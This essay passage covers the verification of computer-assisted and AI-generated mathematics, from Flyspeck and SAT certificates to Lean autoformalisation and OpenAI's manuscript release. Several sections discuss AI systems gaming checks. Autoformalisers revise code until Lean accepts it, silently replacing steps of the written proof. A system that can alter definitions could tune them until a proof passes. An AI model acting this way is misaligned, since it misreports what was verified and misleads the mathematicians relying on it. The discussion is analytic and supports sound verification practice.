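Hales revised the 1998 proof rather than simply translating it into code. As he filled in the details, the text grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal found another way to divide space, which made the text much shorter but required more cases and longer computations. Hales adopted it, and the inequalities in the final version are completely different from the original ones. Hales and colleagues established the theorem with this revised proof, so they do not claim to have shown that the 1998 proof or its code was free of errors.

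The team's completion announcement is dated August 10, 2014, and the official account appeared in a journal in 2017. The work had four parts:

| Part | Proof assistant | Size | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written argument | HOL Light | about 300 pages | about 5 hours |
| List of tame graphs | Isabelle | 18,762 graphs | under a day |
| Linear programs | HOL Light | 43,078 programs | about 15 hours |
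| Nonlinear inequalities | HOL Light | over 23,000 pieces | about 5,000 processor-hours |

The inequalities took so long because HOL Light has to derive each arithmetic result from its rules of logic, which is far slower than using the processor's own arithmetic. Alexey Solovyev, who handled this part, reduced the work by first using ordinary code to determine where to split each box and how many digits to use. HOL Light then did the calculation that way, with full proofs. It took less than a week on Microsoft's cloud, and a second run at Radboud University in the Netherlands gave identical results.

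The team treated the linear programs similarly. An outside solver helped find multipliers for the inequalities that would make their sum a contradiction. HOL Light then only had to multiply and add.

Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow rewrote Hales's Java search for tame graphs in Isabelle, another proof assistant, and proved that the new version could not miss any. Isabelle can turn such a program into ordinary code, run it, and accept the result as a theorem. This is much faster than deriving each step from the rules of logic, but users have to trust the translation and the software that runs the code. The search went through about two billion graphs in a few hours. Hales reports that Solovyev's later experiments suggest HOL Light would need about 3,000 hours.

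The formal proof combines results from several runs of two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. HOL Light proved that the Kepler conjecture follows if the list of tame graphs is complete and the inequalities are true. Separate runs proved the inequalities, and a specially modified version of HOL Light combined their results. The statement about tame graphs came from Isabelle, and someone had to translate it into HOL Light by hand. Hales calls this translation "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project". Checking it is still a much smaller task than the referees faced, because a reader only has to compare two versions of one statement and its definitions.

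Mark Adams, one of the project's managers, also recorded the steps of the main argument and replayed them in HOL Zero, a separate proof assistant. The recorded version takes about 40 minutes to check instead of five hours, largely because it leaves out the search for a proof.

Formalisation led the team to correct hundreds of small errors, but the incomplete argument about polygons remained the most serious one they found. They also discovered a bug in how the Java program handled symmetry. The 1998 calculation never ran the faulty code, so its output was correct and rerunning it would not have revealed the problem. The same bug caused an early draft of the revised proof to miss two graphs, which would have left two possible counterexamples unexamined if nobody had noticed.

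Flyspeck's half a million lines took about 20 work-years. In 2008, Hales said that formalising a textbook page usually took one week of work, which cost $150 at outsourced wages. At that rate, formalising the 100,000 pages he suggested as a core of mathematics would take roughly 2,000 work-years.

### When AI systems do the formalising

In the same 2008 article, Hales wrote that most fully automatic proof tools worked at the level of undergraduate homework and were "not ready to take on the Riemann hypothesis". People still had to translate proofs into code by hand. AI systems can now do much of this translation, which mathematicians call autoformalisation. Hales describes how quickly it became practical.

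In September 2025, the company Math Inc. used AI to formalise the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among larger numbers, but people had to step in whenever the system got stuck. In January 2026, Josef Urban, who had also rechecked Flyspeck, reported that AI had formalised large parts of a topology textbook in two weeks, producing 130,000 lines. In May, a group at Meta announced that it had formalised a large part of 26 mathematics textbooks.

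Math Inc. had meanwhile moved on to sphere packing, the subject of Flyspeck. In March 2026 it announced a formal proof of the densest packing in 24 dimensions, about a week after one for 8 dimensions. Before pruning, the 24-dimensional proof was about as long as Flyspeck. Formalizing it was easier than Flyspeck in one respect, because the original proof, by Maryna Viazovska and her collaborators, is much shorter than Hales's.

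Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced on September 4, 2026, was much larger, at 13 million lines, and took Claude 11 days. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed its proof in the 1990s using a great deal of modern number theory, and by 2008 computer scientists had listed formalising it as a leading challenge for their field.

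These comparisons show a large fall in human labour and waiting time, but they exclude the cost of running the AI. The formal proofs can also be hard to reuse, because a mathematician who wants to build on a lemma from the Fermat proof may have to find it among millions of lines.

Some enthusiasts want to go much further. The mathematician Jared Lichtman has launched a project to translate "all known math into formal code". In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support that goal but worry about pursuing it hastily. They argue that when a theorem is already beyond serious doubt, a formal proof is valuable mainly because people can use it to do more mathematics. They expect the Fermat code to have little lasting value, and Buzzard is continuing his own formalisation of a more modern proof.

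In another example from sphere packing, a group of mathematicians was already formalising the 8-dimensional result when Math Inc. released its AI-written code. The group tried to clean up the code but found it easier to discard it and do the work properly, still with plenty of help from AI.

They also consider a poor formalisation of existing results worse than none. They warn that a rushed project could do lasting damage by discouraging better work and disrupting the practices that research depends on. If it failed publicly, it might be hard to try again.

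The case for formalising mathematics well is that a good library would make future research easier. Mathematicians could look for connections between fields, and AI systems could check their reasoning in Lean as they worked and discard the steps that failed. Later authors would also not have to prove everything again. Flyspeck benefited from Harrison's work on geometry and calculus in HOL Light, and helped the HOL Light library grow. But single-purpose code was a problem even before AI. The Flyspeck team wrote most of its own lemmas only for the Kepler proof, and Hales says they need more work before others can easily use them.

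The evidence for waste is stronger than the evidence for lasting damage. In the 8-dimensional case, the mathematicians lost time but went on to do the job well. The danger may be greater for less famous theorems, because an existing formal proof could leave nobody with much reason to write a better one. Avigad and colleagues also recognise that even unpleasant code can be useful when people doubt a result. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Avigad and colleagues found the written proof mostly incomprehensible, but the Lean version left little doubt that the solution was correct.

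## Certificates that make an answer cheaper to check than to find

Some answers come with a certificate that lets people check them directly, without a formal proof or a second run of the computation. Multiplying 83 by 97 to confirm a factorisation of 8,051 takes less work than finding the factors, and the difference is far greater for larger numbers. Volunteers in the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS), who look for primes of the form 2ⁿ − 1, found a 45-digit divisor of 2¹⁷⁵⁰⁴¹⁴¹ − 1, which has more than five million digits.

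A checker can confirm the 45-digit factor without writing out five million digits. GIMPS's *Mathematics and Research Strategy* demonstrates the method on a smaller claim, that 47 divides 2²³ − 1. In binary, 23 is 10111. The checker starts with 1 and reads these digits from left to right. At each digit it squares the current value, doubles the result if the digit is 1, and keeps only the remainder after division by 47. The remainders are 2, 4, 32, 27 and 1. The final 1 means that 2²³ is one more than a multiple of 47, so 47 divides 2²³ − 1. Checking the 45-digit factor takes 25 such steps, however long the volunteers spent looking for it.

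### Freivalds' test

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the usual method takes about n³ multiplications, because the product has n² entries and each one takes n multiplications. Faster methods exist, but checking a product with a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 is faster still. *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016) credits the test with opening up the study of "certifying algorithms".

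Suppose someone claims that AB = C, where A, B and C are n × n matrices. The checker picks a vector r of n random 0s and 1s, computes Br, then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr. The checker never computes AB, and each of the three products takes only about n² multiplications.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The claimed product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), but the last entry should be 50. There are four possible choices of r:

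| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Error exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | no |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | yes |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | yes |

Each trial misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/2. If C has an error in column j, then once the other entries of r are chosen, changing the j-th entry from 0 to 1 changes the difference between A(Br) and Cr, so at least one of the two values makes the difference nonzero and exposes the error. The chance that twenty trials, each with a fresh random list, all miss the error is less than one in a million. For n = 10,000, twenty trials take about 6 billion multiplications, compared with a trillion for redoing the product in the usual way.

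The randomness matters because someone who knew that r would be (1, 0) could put any numbers in the second column of C undetected. Older fault-detection methods use fixed checksums, and *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) points out that infinitely many error patterns leave those sums unchanged.

The saving also depends on the problem. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on delegating a language model's computations to another machine, notes that the test saves no work when the task is multiplying a matrix by a single vector. Checking the answer then takes about as much work as computing it.

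### When the answer is that no solution exists

An example is enough to prove that something exists, but proving that no example exists requires ruling out every candidate, and the certificate can be enormous.

Schur numbers illustrate both kinds of claim. The task is to colour the whole numbers from 1 to n so that a, b and c never all have the same colour when a + b = c, where a and b may be equal. Two colours are enough for n = 4, with 1 and 4 red and 2 and 3 blue. Heule (2017) explains in *Schur Number Five* why they are not enough for n = 5. If 1 is red, 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2. Then 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4. But then 5 would have to be blue because 1 + 4 = 5, and red because 2 + 3 = 5.

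A SAT solver is a program for problems like this. It takes yes-or-no variables, such as "3 is red", and conditions on them, and looks for values that meet every condition. If it finds none, it can log the new conditions it derived along the way. For the numbers up to 5, the log needs only two lines. The first line is "1 is not red". A separate checker assumes that 1 is red, follows the forced moves above, reaches a contradiction and accepts the line. The second line is the claim that the conditions are now contradictory. The checker confirms it by starting with 1 blue and following the same moves with the colours swapped.

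The checker does not guess or search, so it can be a much simpler program than the solver. The standard log format, DRAT, also permits some steps that do not follow logically from the conditions. For instance, a solver may colour the number 1 red, since the two colours are interchangeable. The checker accepts such a step only if it can confirm that the step would not make a solvable problem unsolvable.

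The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is to split the positive whole numbers into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, showed that such a split exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. A computer can check a split of the first 7,824 numbers in a second.

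To rule out 7,825, they divided the problem into a million cases. The computation took about 35,000 processor-hours, or two days on 800 cores. It produced a log of almost 200 terabytes, which took another 16,000 processor-hours to check. The log was too big to share, so they published a 68-gigabyte file describing how they had divided the problem. Anyone with enough computing power can use the file to regenerate the log and check it.

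An ordinary checker may have bugs. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports a second check of the same result by a checker that had been formally proved correct. Solving the cases again took 508 processor-days, and converting the log to a more detailed format took 871. The verified checker took 2,608 processor-days, about five times as long as the solving.

The proof for Schur number five was bigger still. Heule's computers took less than a minute to find a valid colouring of the numbers up to 160 with five colours, and more than 14 processor-years to show that none exists for the numbers up to 161. The solver added 11 trillion conditions during the search, and the final log filled more than two petabytes when compressed. Heule checked it with a program verified in the proof assistant ACL2. The program confirmed that each of about ten million cases was impossible and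 that together they covered every colouring. Heule had also fixed the order of the colours so that the solver didn't have to try 120 equivalent versions of each colouring, and the program confirmed that this had not made the solver miss a solution. Preparing and checking the detailed log took 36 processor-years.

The ordinary check of the Pythagorean triples log took less than half as long as the search, but both verified checks took longer than the searches they confirmed. The verified checks are still useful because they reduce what people have to trust. Heule had modified the solver for speed and run 2,400 copies at once, but if any copy had made a mistake, the checker would have rejected the resulting log.

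A certificate that something exists can be small even when nobody can settle the whole question. *A new lower bound for the sixth Schur number* (Chen, Zhu and Long, 2026) prints six lists that divide the numbers up to 537 into six colours, one number further than a record set in 2000. A program can check the lists with about 27,000 additions. Nobody knows whether 538 can be reached, and Heule thought that finding the exact limit for six colours might be beyond any computational method.

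### Lam's problem

Before solvers could produce such logs, mathematicians had to rely on the search itself. In the 1980s Clement Lam and colleagues ran a search for a projective plane of order 10. It would have 111 points and 111 lines, with 11 points on each line. Any two lines would meet at exactly one point, and any two points would lie on exactly one line. Projective planes exist for every smaller order except 6, which theory rules out. Anyone who found one of order 10 could certify it with a 111 × 111 table showing which points lie on which lines.

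Theory and earlier searches had shown that a plane of order 10 would have to contain exactly 24,675 patterns of a certain kind, each with 19 points. Lam's team listed more than half a million possible arrangements of part of the plane around such a pattern and tried to extend each one to a complete plane, but none could be extended. The search ended in November 1988, after about two years on one computer and three months on a CRAY-1A supercomputer.

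In *Is This Really the End?*, Lam called this "only an experimental result" and asked for independent verification. The CRAY was known to change a stored bit at random about once every thousand hours, so Lam expected two or three undetected errors. The team found one by chance when they reran some cases after a hardware problem and got a different count for one of them.

Lam argued that such errors probably did not matter. If a plane existed, the search could have reached it from any of its 24,675 patterns. Even if all of them led to the same starting arrangement, the chance that three random errors among half a million arrangements would affect that one would be about six in a million. This is a good argument about random faults, but a programming mistake could affect many arrangements in the same way. Lam's team had guarded against mistakes by comparing two programs on selected cases.

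In 2011 a master's student named Roy repeated the search with new code and also found no plane. Bright, Cheung and colleagues then translated the problem for SAT solvers in *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem* (2020). The hardest part produced about 110 tebibytes of logs, which a separate program took 33,000 processor-hours to check. This search found no plane either, but its counts of starting arrangements did not match the earlier ones.

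The arrangements fall into 45 groups, and the new counts differed from those of 1989 in eight. In one group Lam's team had reported 5,958 arrangements, while Bright and colleagues found 8,040 and verified that no two were equivalent. The 1989 count was too high in the other seven groups, which partly offset the shortfall, so the two totals, 639,624 and 639,075, differ by only 549. Roy's total matched neither. Nobody can trace the cause of the discrepancies, because the code and data from both earlier searches are gone.

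*Can We Trust the Machine?* (Bright, 2026) describes how a SAT solver found a 51-column partial plane that Roy's search had supposedly ruled out. Anyone can check that this partial plane follows the rules. The earlier searches had reached the right conclusion, but their agreement concealed mistakes that could have mattered.

### Replacing the second run

GIMPS used to run every long computation twice. If volunteers find no factor of a number 2ᵖ − 1, their computers test whether it is prime. The test mostly involves squaring a value about p times, each time keeping the remainder after division by 2ᵖ − 1, and can take up to a month. If the number is not prime, the test usually reveals no factor, so the volunteer has no simple evidence that the result is correct.

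A second volunteer would therefore repeat the test, typically about eight years later, and GIMPS would compare the last 64 bits of the two results. The repeat was worthwhile because about 1.5% of the first tests were wrong even when the software had reported no serious errors. In 2020 GIMPS started using a proof devised by the cryptographer Krzysztof Pietrzak, which takes less than a hundredth as long to check as the test takes to repeat.

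Suppose a volunteer claims that squaring x repeatedly, T times in all, gives y. The volunteer also sends z, the value after T/2 squarings. This splits the claim into two shorter ones: T/2 squarings lead from x to z, and T/2 more lead from z to y. The checker picks a random number r and merges them into the single claim that T/2 squarings lead from xʳz to zʳy. If both shorter claims are true, so is the merged one, because squaring a product squares each factor. If either is false, the merged claim is supposed to be false too, except with a tiny probability. Each round halves the number of squarings, so about 25 rounds reduce 30 million squarings to one. Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an interactive proof. In practice, software derives r from the volunteer's data, so nobody has to wait for a reply.

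*Certifying Giant Nonprimes*, by Hoffmann, Hubáček, Pietrzak and colleagues, shows how to fake the proof that GIMPS says "cannot be faked". A cheat can change the signs of both y and z. Whenever r is odd, the signs cancel except for one at the start of the merged claim, and that one disappears at the first squaring, which turns the false claim into a true one. A malicious volunteer could use this to make the project dismiss a real prime.

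The proof GIMPS uses is still very good at catching hardware errors, since these don't involve signs deliberately chosen to fool the check. Hoffmann and colleagues also give a version that resists cheating for Proth numbers, a related family. For a nine-million-digit example, making and checking the proof adds less than a thousandth of the work of repeating the test.

### Counterexamples and constructions from AI systems

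When an AI system finds an explicit example, people can check it without knowing anything about the system. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerned maps that use polynomials to send each point to another. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near a point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first.

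On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge posted on X that "the jacobian conjecture is false", as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* recounts. Alpöge thanked the mathematician Akhil Mathew for suggesting the problem and Anthropic's model Claude Fable for working on it during the World Cup final. The post gave a map that sends (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

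- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

*On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) sets out the check. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, which computer algebra software can confirm almost immediately. The points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, the last coordinate of its image is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, and the other coordinates take a few more lines of arithmetic. The map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) to three different points.

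Lean checks appeared the same day, and *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) verified the map in Isabelle. Leaving any extra coordinates unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension, but the two-dimensional conjecture is still open. The map came without an explanation of why it works, but by September *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) had described a method a person could follow to find a counterexample.

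AI systems are well suited to this kind of problem because they can propose huge numbers of candidates, and a quick check discards the bad ones. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, a language model rewrites programs and an automatic test scores the results. AlphaEvolve found a way to place 593 equal balls around a central one in 11-dimensional space so that all of them touch it and none overlap, beating the previous record of 592. A short program can confirm the arrangement by comparing about 175,000 pairs of balls.

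*FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026) applies an earlier DeepMind system of this type to a variant of Schur's problem in which a and b must be different. Any colouring the system finds is also its own certificate.

Optimising an AI system to pass a check is much less dangerous when the check covers every requirement for a correct answer. For example, a system rewarded for finding an arrangement of balls that passes every distance test can succeed only by arranging them correctly, unless it finds a fault in the test.

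### Questions without a short certificate

Many results cannot be proved by one example. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The disproof concerns how fast the maximum number of pairs can grow as n increases, as joseluischavezcalva describes in *Counterexample Machines*. No single arrangement of points, however large, could establish that, so readers need a proof covering infinitely many arrangements. Similarly, the arrangement of 593 balls does not show that 594 is impossible. Most computer scientists also believe that some unsolvable SAT problems have no short certificate in any format, in which case better solvers would not always shorten the logs.

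Even a complete certificate covers only what its checker tests. The checker for Schur number five confirmed that a list of conditions was contradictory. Heule had generated the list with about a dozen lines of C code, which were short enough to read but had not been formally proved correct. If the code had added a wrong condition, the checker could have certified a false answer. The colourings of the numbers up to 160 give some protection against this, because a wrong condition might well have ruled them out too. For the Pythagorean triples, other researchers later produced a formal proof based on the SAT encoding.

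Lam's problem, the question of whether a projective plane of order ten exists, still lacks a certificate for the whole result. The solver's logs show that certain lists of conditions have no solution, but the link to projective planes depends on results from a 1974 doctoral thesis and on the scripts that generated the conditions. Curtis Bright hopes that people will eventually verify the encodings in a proof assistant such as Lean.

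## Whether the checked statement is the claimed statement

If someone verifies the encodings of Lam's problem in Lean, the only task left for people will be to read the formal statement (the theorem as written in code) and decide whether it means what mathematicians mean by "there is no projective plane of order ten". A kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement matches what people intended.

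Buzzard gives an example on Xena. With the variables renamed, it looks like this:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

In words, the statement is that for all natural numbers x, y, z and n, if n is at least 3, then xⁿ + yⁿ does not equal zⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Fermat's Last Theorem, which it resembles, also requires x, y and z to be nonzero.

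A mistake that makes the statement false does little harm, because a false statement has no proof, and anyone who tried to prove it would get stuck and probably find out why. Mistakes that leave the statement true are more dangerous. Take the claim that every prime number below 10 is 2, 3, 5 or 7. Typing 8 instead of 7 makes the claim false, so no proof will pass. Adding 9 to the list, or writing "every even prime", leaves the claim true, and the kernel will accept a proof of something weaker than the author meant.

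The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who think they have proved something, warns that anyone can give any complicated statement the name `TheRiemannHypothesis`. Users can also redefine the natural numbers or addition, so that a line that looks exactly like Fermat's Last Theorem means something else.

### Statements that take thousands of lines

Someone who knows Lean would probably notice the missing condition in a two-line statement. But a statement uses definitions, which use other definitions, and a mistake in any of them can change what the statement means. Human experts review Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, so a reader can usually stop checking on reaching Mathlib's definitions. Newer or more specialised subjects may need definitions that Mathlib doesn't have.

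In November 2026, Xena described a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture in geometry. The statement alone relied on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry, and the simple ones are the building blocks of the others, much as primes are for whole numbers. The classification places every finite simple group either in one of several infinite families or among 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. The file with Axiom's statement of the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of these are crucial because they contain the definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, and he thought that by far the best evidence that the statement was correct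 was that Axiom's code proved it.

A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups is itself evidence that the groups are defined correctly. Suppose the definition of one sporadic group described a different group. The intended group would then be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. If the kernel is sound, nobody could have proved it. The proof therefore rules out many possible mistakes in the definitions.

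The argument doesn't work for definitions that are too broad, because letting in extra groups leaves the theorem true, like adding 9 to the list of primes. In the worst case, the definition of one family might cover every finite simple group, which would make the theorem trivial. Provability is also weaker evidence if an AI system can change the definitions while it looks for a proof, because it could keep adjusting them until a proof goes through, whether or not the resulting statement is the right one.

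### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The same question came up hundreds of times at once on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits the results to an internal model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed to have solved 63% of the problems fully and special cases of another 27%.

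Buzzard estimates that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. According to OpenAI's repository, as quoted in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026), about 42% of the main results have formalisations. In the repository, OpenAI also warns that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

Of the 290 results with Lean code, about 38, or about one in eight, have code that never states the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove, without restrictions, Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Xena calls even this an impressive achievement, but checking the code confirms only the corollary.

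For the other 250 or so, somebody still has to compare the formal statement with the paper. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that no one had yet confirmed that the statements matched. More than a month later, Buzzard wrote that people had still not done such tests systematically, though he had no reason to expect failures.

The sign error behind the three withdrawals invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, and the changes included repaired proofs and corrected statements. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch he expected people to find more errors.

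None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. This is consistent with formalisation catching sign errors, but it is weak evidence because all three papers shared the same error. More than half of the papers in the release had no Lean code, so that error was more likely than not to appear among them even if formalisation made no difference.

### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

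Even if the formal statement is right, the formal proof may not follow the written one. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, for example, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked a chatbot running GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a deliberately wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0, instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The chatbot used the correct factorisation and returned a valid Lean proof, which confirmed the theorem but not the argument it was supposed to translate.

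They then compared the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", or develop a singularity in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company started work on the proof only a week before announcing the result on September 8. OpenAI described the Lean code as formalising the paper's results.

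One lemma in the paper concerns a function F that repeats in two directions, like a wallpaper pattern. The proof has to undo a certain kind of differentiation and bound the result. The paper says that bounds on the first m + 4 derivatives of F are enough to bound the first m derivatives of the result, but the closest Lean theorem requires bounds on the first m + 5 derivatives of F.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. F is a sum of waves with different frequencies k. Undoing the differentiation can enlarge a wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|, while each extra derivative of F that can be bounded multiplies the bound on the wave's size by 1/(1 + |k|). Four extra derivatives offset the enlargement and leave 1/(1 + |k|)³, which has a finite sum over all frequencies in two dimensions. The Lean proof sums 1/(1 + |k|)⁴ instead, so it needs one more derivative. F is smooth, meaning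 it has derivatives of every order, so the weaker bound was enough for the Lean proof.

The other mismatch, which involves more than a number, is in a later step that bounds an integral involving pressure. The paper's bound uses only the size of a velocity difference, while the Lean bound also uses how quickly that difference varies in space. The paper cites a known theorem for this step, but the Lean proof uses a different fact that is easier to establish.

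Neither mismatch casts doubt on the Lean theorem. If its formal statement correctly describes blow-up, the Lean proof shows that blow-up happens. Bastounis and colleagues say this too. They argue that the Lean proof does not check the written one, but they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. This matters to a mathematician who wants to learn the method or reuse a lemma, because the lemma in the paper may not be the one Lean checked.

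The mismatches are unsurprising, because in autoformalisation an AI system usually revises its code until Lean accepts a proof of the theorem, whether or not that proof follows the written argument. If a step in the written argument is wrong, the system has to replace it to succeed. It may also replace a correct step that is hard to formalise. GPT-6 Astra helped find the differences and described each of the two in about three minutes, but Bastounis and colleagues took much longer to confirm them by hand.

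### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues make the separate and much broader claim that faithful autoformalisation is harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will ever stop, and Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case.

Their theorem uses an artificial family of definitions. In each one, N is the smallest natural number n for which a certain polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers, r = 1/(N + 1), and the claim is that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the statement makes sense only if N exists.

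The equation x + y = n always has a solution, x = n and y = 0, so there is no smallest n without one. Lean's standard function for finding the smallest number in a set returns 0 if the set is empty, so a careless translation would make N = 0 and r = 1. Lean would then accept the identity, even though r was never properly defined.

No algorithm can tell in every case whether N exists. For any computer program, there is a polynomial equation that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program stops on input n. For that equation, N exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input. Even a machine that could always tell whether a program stops on a given input would have to check infinitely many inputs before it could conclude that N doesn't exist. Definitions with more layers of "for every" and "there exists" make the problem harder without limit, which is the sense in which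 Bastounis and colleagues call it harder than any computational problem.

The theorem concerns the worst case and rules out a translator that always gives either a faithful translation or a correct verdict that none exists. Human translators can't do that either. In practice, someone who defines N as the smallest number with some property usually has a reason to think such a number exists, and a translator can ask for a proof. If no proof turns up, the translator can report that N's existence is unresolved, or add "if N exists" to the statement. Similarly, programmers can often prove that a particular program stops, although no method works for all programs. The theorem gives no estimate of how often AI systems mistranslate the mathematics that people actually write.

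The experience with Meta's 26 textbooks is more worrying. The system produced about 45,000 Lean declarations, but Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at some of them and were unimpressed. For one book, Meta said it had formalised 56% of the target statements, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that in algebraic geometry the system had proved exactly the results already in Mathlib. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful mainly by using other AI systems. This was in spring 2026 and newer models may do better, but it shows that a large body of code can pass Lean's checks and still misstate the mathematics.

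### An audit that needed correcting

Human reviewers can also misread a proof. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI published ten earlier results as a book-length manuscript with Lean code. Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki audited the chapter on quantum parallel repetition, which concerns games where two players who share entangled particles answer questions separately. The theorem is that if the players can't win one game with certainty, their chance of winning n copies at once shrinks exponentially with n.

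One lemma builds a small set of games such that, if the players win all of them, they probably win a typical game among the rest. It starts with an empty set. While the average chance of *losing* the remaining games is above some number δ, it adds a game whose chance of being lost is above δ. The probability of winning every game in the set shrinks with each addition, so this can't go on for long.

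The auditors first reported that OpenAI had the condition backwards and had written the average chance of *winning*. Their counterexample has δ = 0.1 and two games that the players always win or lose together, with a 95% chance of winning. The average chance of winning is above 0.1, so the procedure should pick a game with more than a 10% chance of losing, but each game has only a 5% chance.

The counterexample was valid, but OpenAI had not made the mistake. In the manuscript, a bar over a symbol turns "win" into "lose", and the auditors' PDF text extractor had dropped the bar. The auditors withdrew the criticism on August 25 in a revised version of *Auditing an AI-Generated Mathematical Proof* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026). The lemma needed no repair, and they proved it again from scratch.

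The Lean code covered the chapter's main theorem, for any finite sets of questions and answers and any probabilities of asking each question. It had no missing proofs and used only Lean's standard axioms. The auditors compared it with the written theorem and found no obvious weakening. But a Lean proof could not have settled the dispute over the lemma. If the written lemma really had been backwards, the AI system might have silently corrected it in the code, as the chatbot did with the cubic polynomial, so someone had to check the typeset page.

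Sienicki and Sienicki also collected 18 assessments covering all ten chapters, and report that no confirmed error in a main result remains. The assessments varied in depth and did not come from 18 independent reviewers, so their result is encouraging but far from a full check.

### Making the statement easier to check

For well-known theorems, an author can use an existing formal statement instead of writing one. Mathlib includes statements of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis that its maintainers have checked. Anyone who proves one of these exact statements avoids most of the translation problem. For theorems not stated in Mathlib, a Lean expert needs to be able to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim, according to the Lean community guide. That is reasonable for one theorem but a lot of work for a release with hundreds.

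Authors can help by proving sanity lemmas, simple facts that should hold if a definition is right. For example, the smallest sporadic group is the only simple group with 7,920 elements, so a proof that the group defined in the code is simple and has 7,920 elements would show that it is the right one. For a definition that uses "the smallest number such that", a useful lemma would show that such a number exists, because Lean uses a default value of 0 when it doesn't.

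It also helps to alter one condition or constant in the statement at a time and run the check again, as Eigner and colleagues suggest. If a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem still worked after someone changed "n is at least 3" to "n is at least 2", something would be badly wrong, since 3² + 4² = 5². They also recommend translating the code literally back into words and comparing the result with the original claim. This can expose a changed condition, but the translation may contain its own mistakes.

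Eigner and colleagues go a little too far in saying that agreement between AI systems is never evidence that a translation is faithful. If two systems write formal statements separately and someone proves the statements equivalent, a slip by only one of them becomes unlikely. The proof would not catch a misreading that both systems share, which is the risk Eigner and colleagues point to, and systems trained on similar data may well misread a claim in the same way.

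Authors can also put the statement and any new definitions in a short file separate from the proof. A reader can then concentrate on that file, while a separate program checks that the long proof proves the statement in it. This works best when the definitions are short, as in Gonthier's formal proof of the four colour theorem. The classification of finite simple groups would still leave about 5,600 lines to read, but a few experts could read them all.

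## Errors in the proof checker itself

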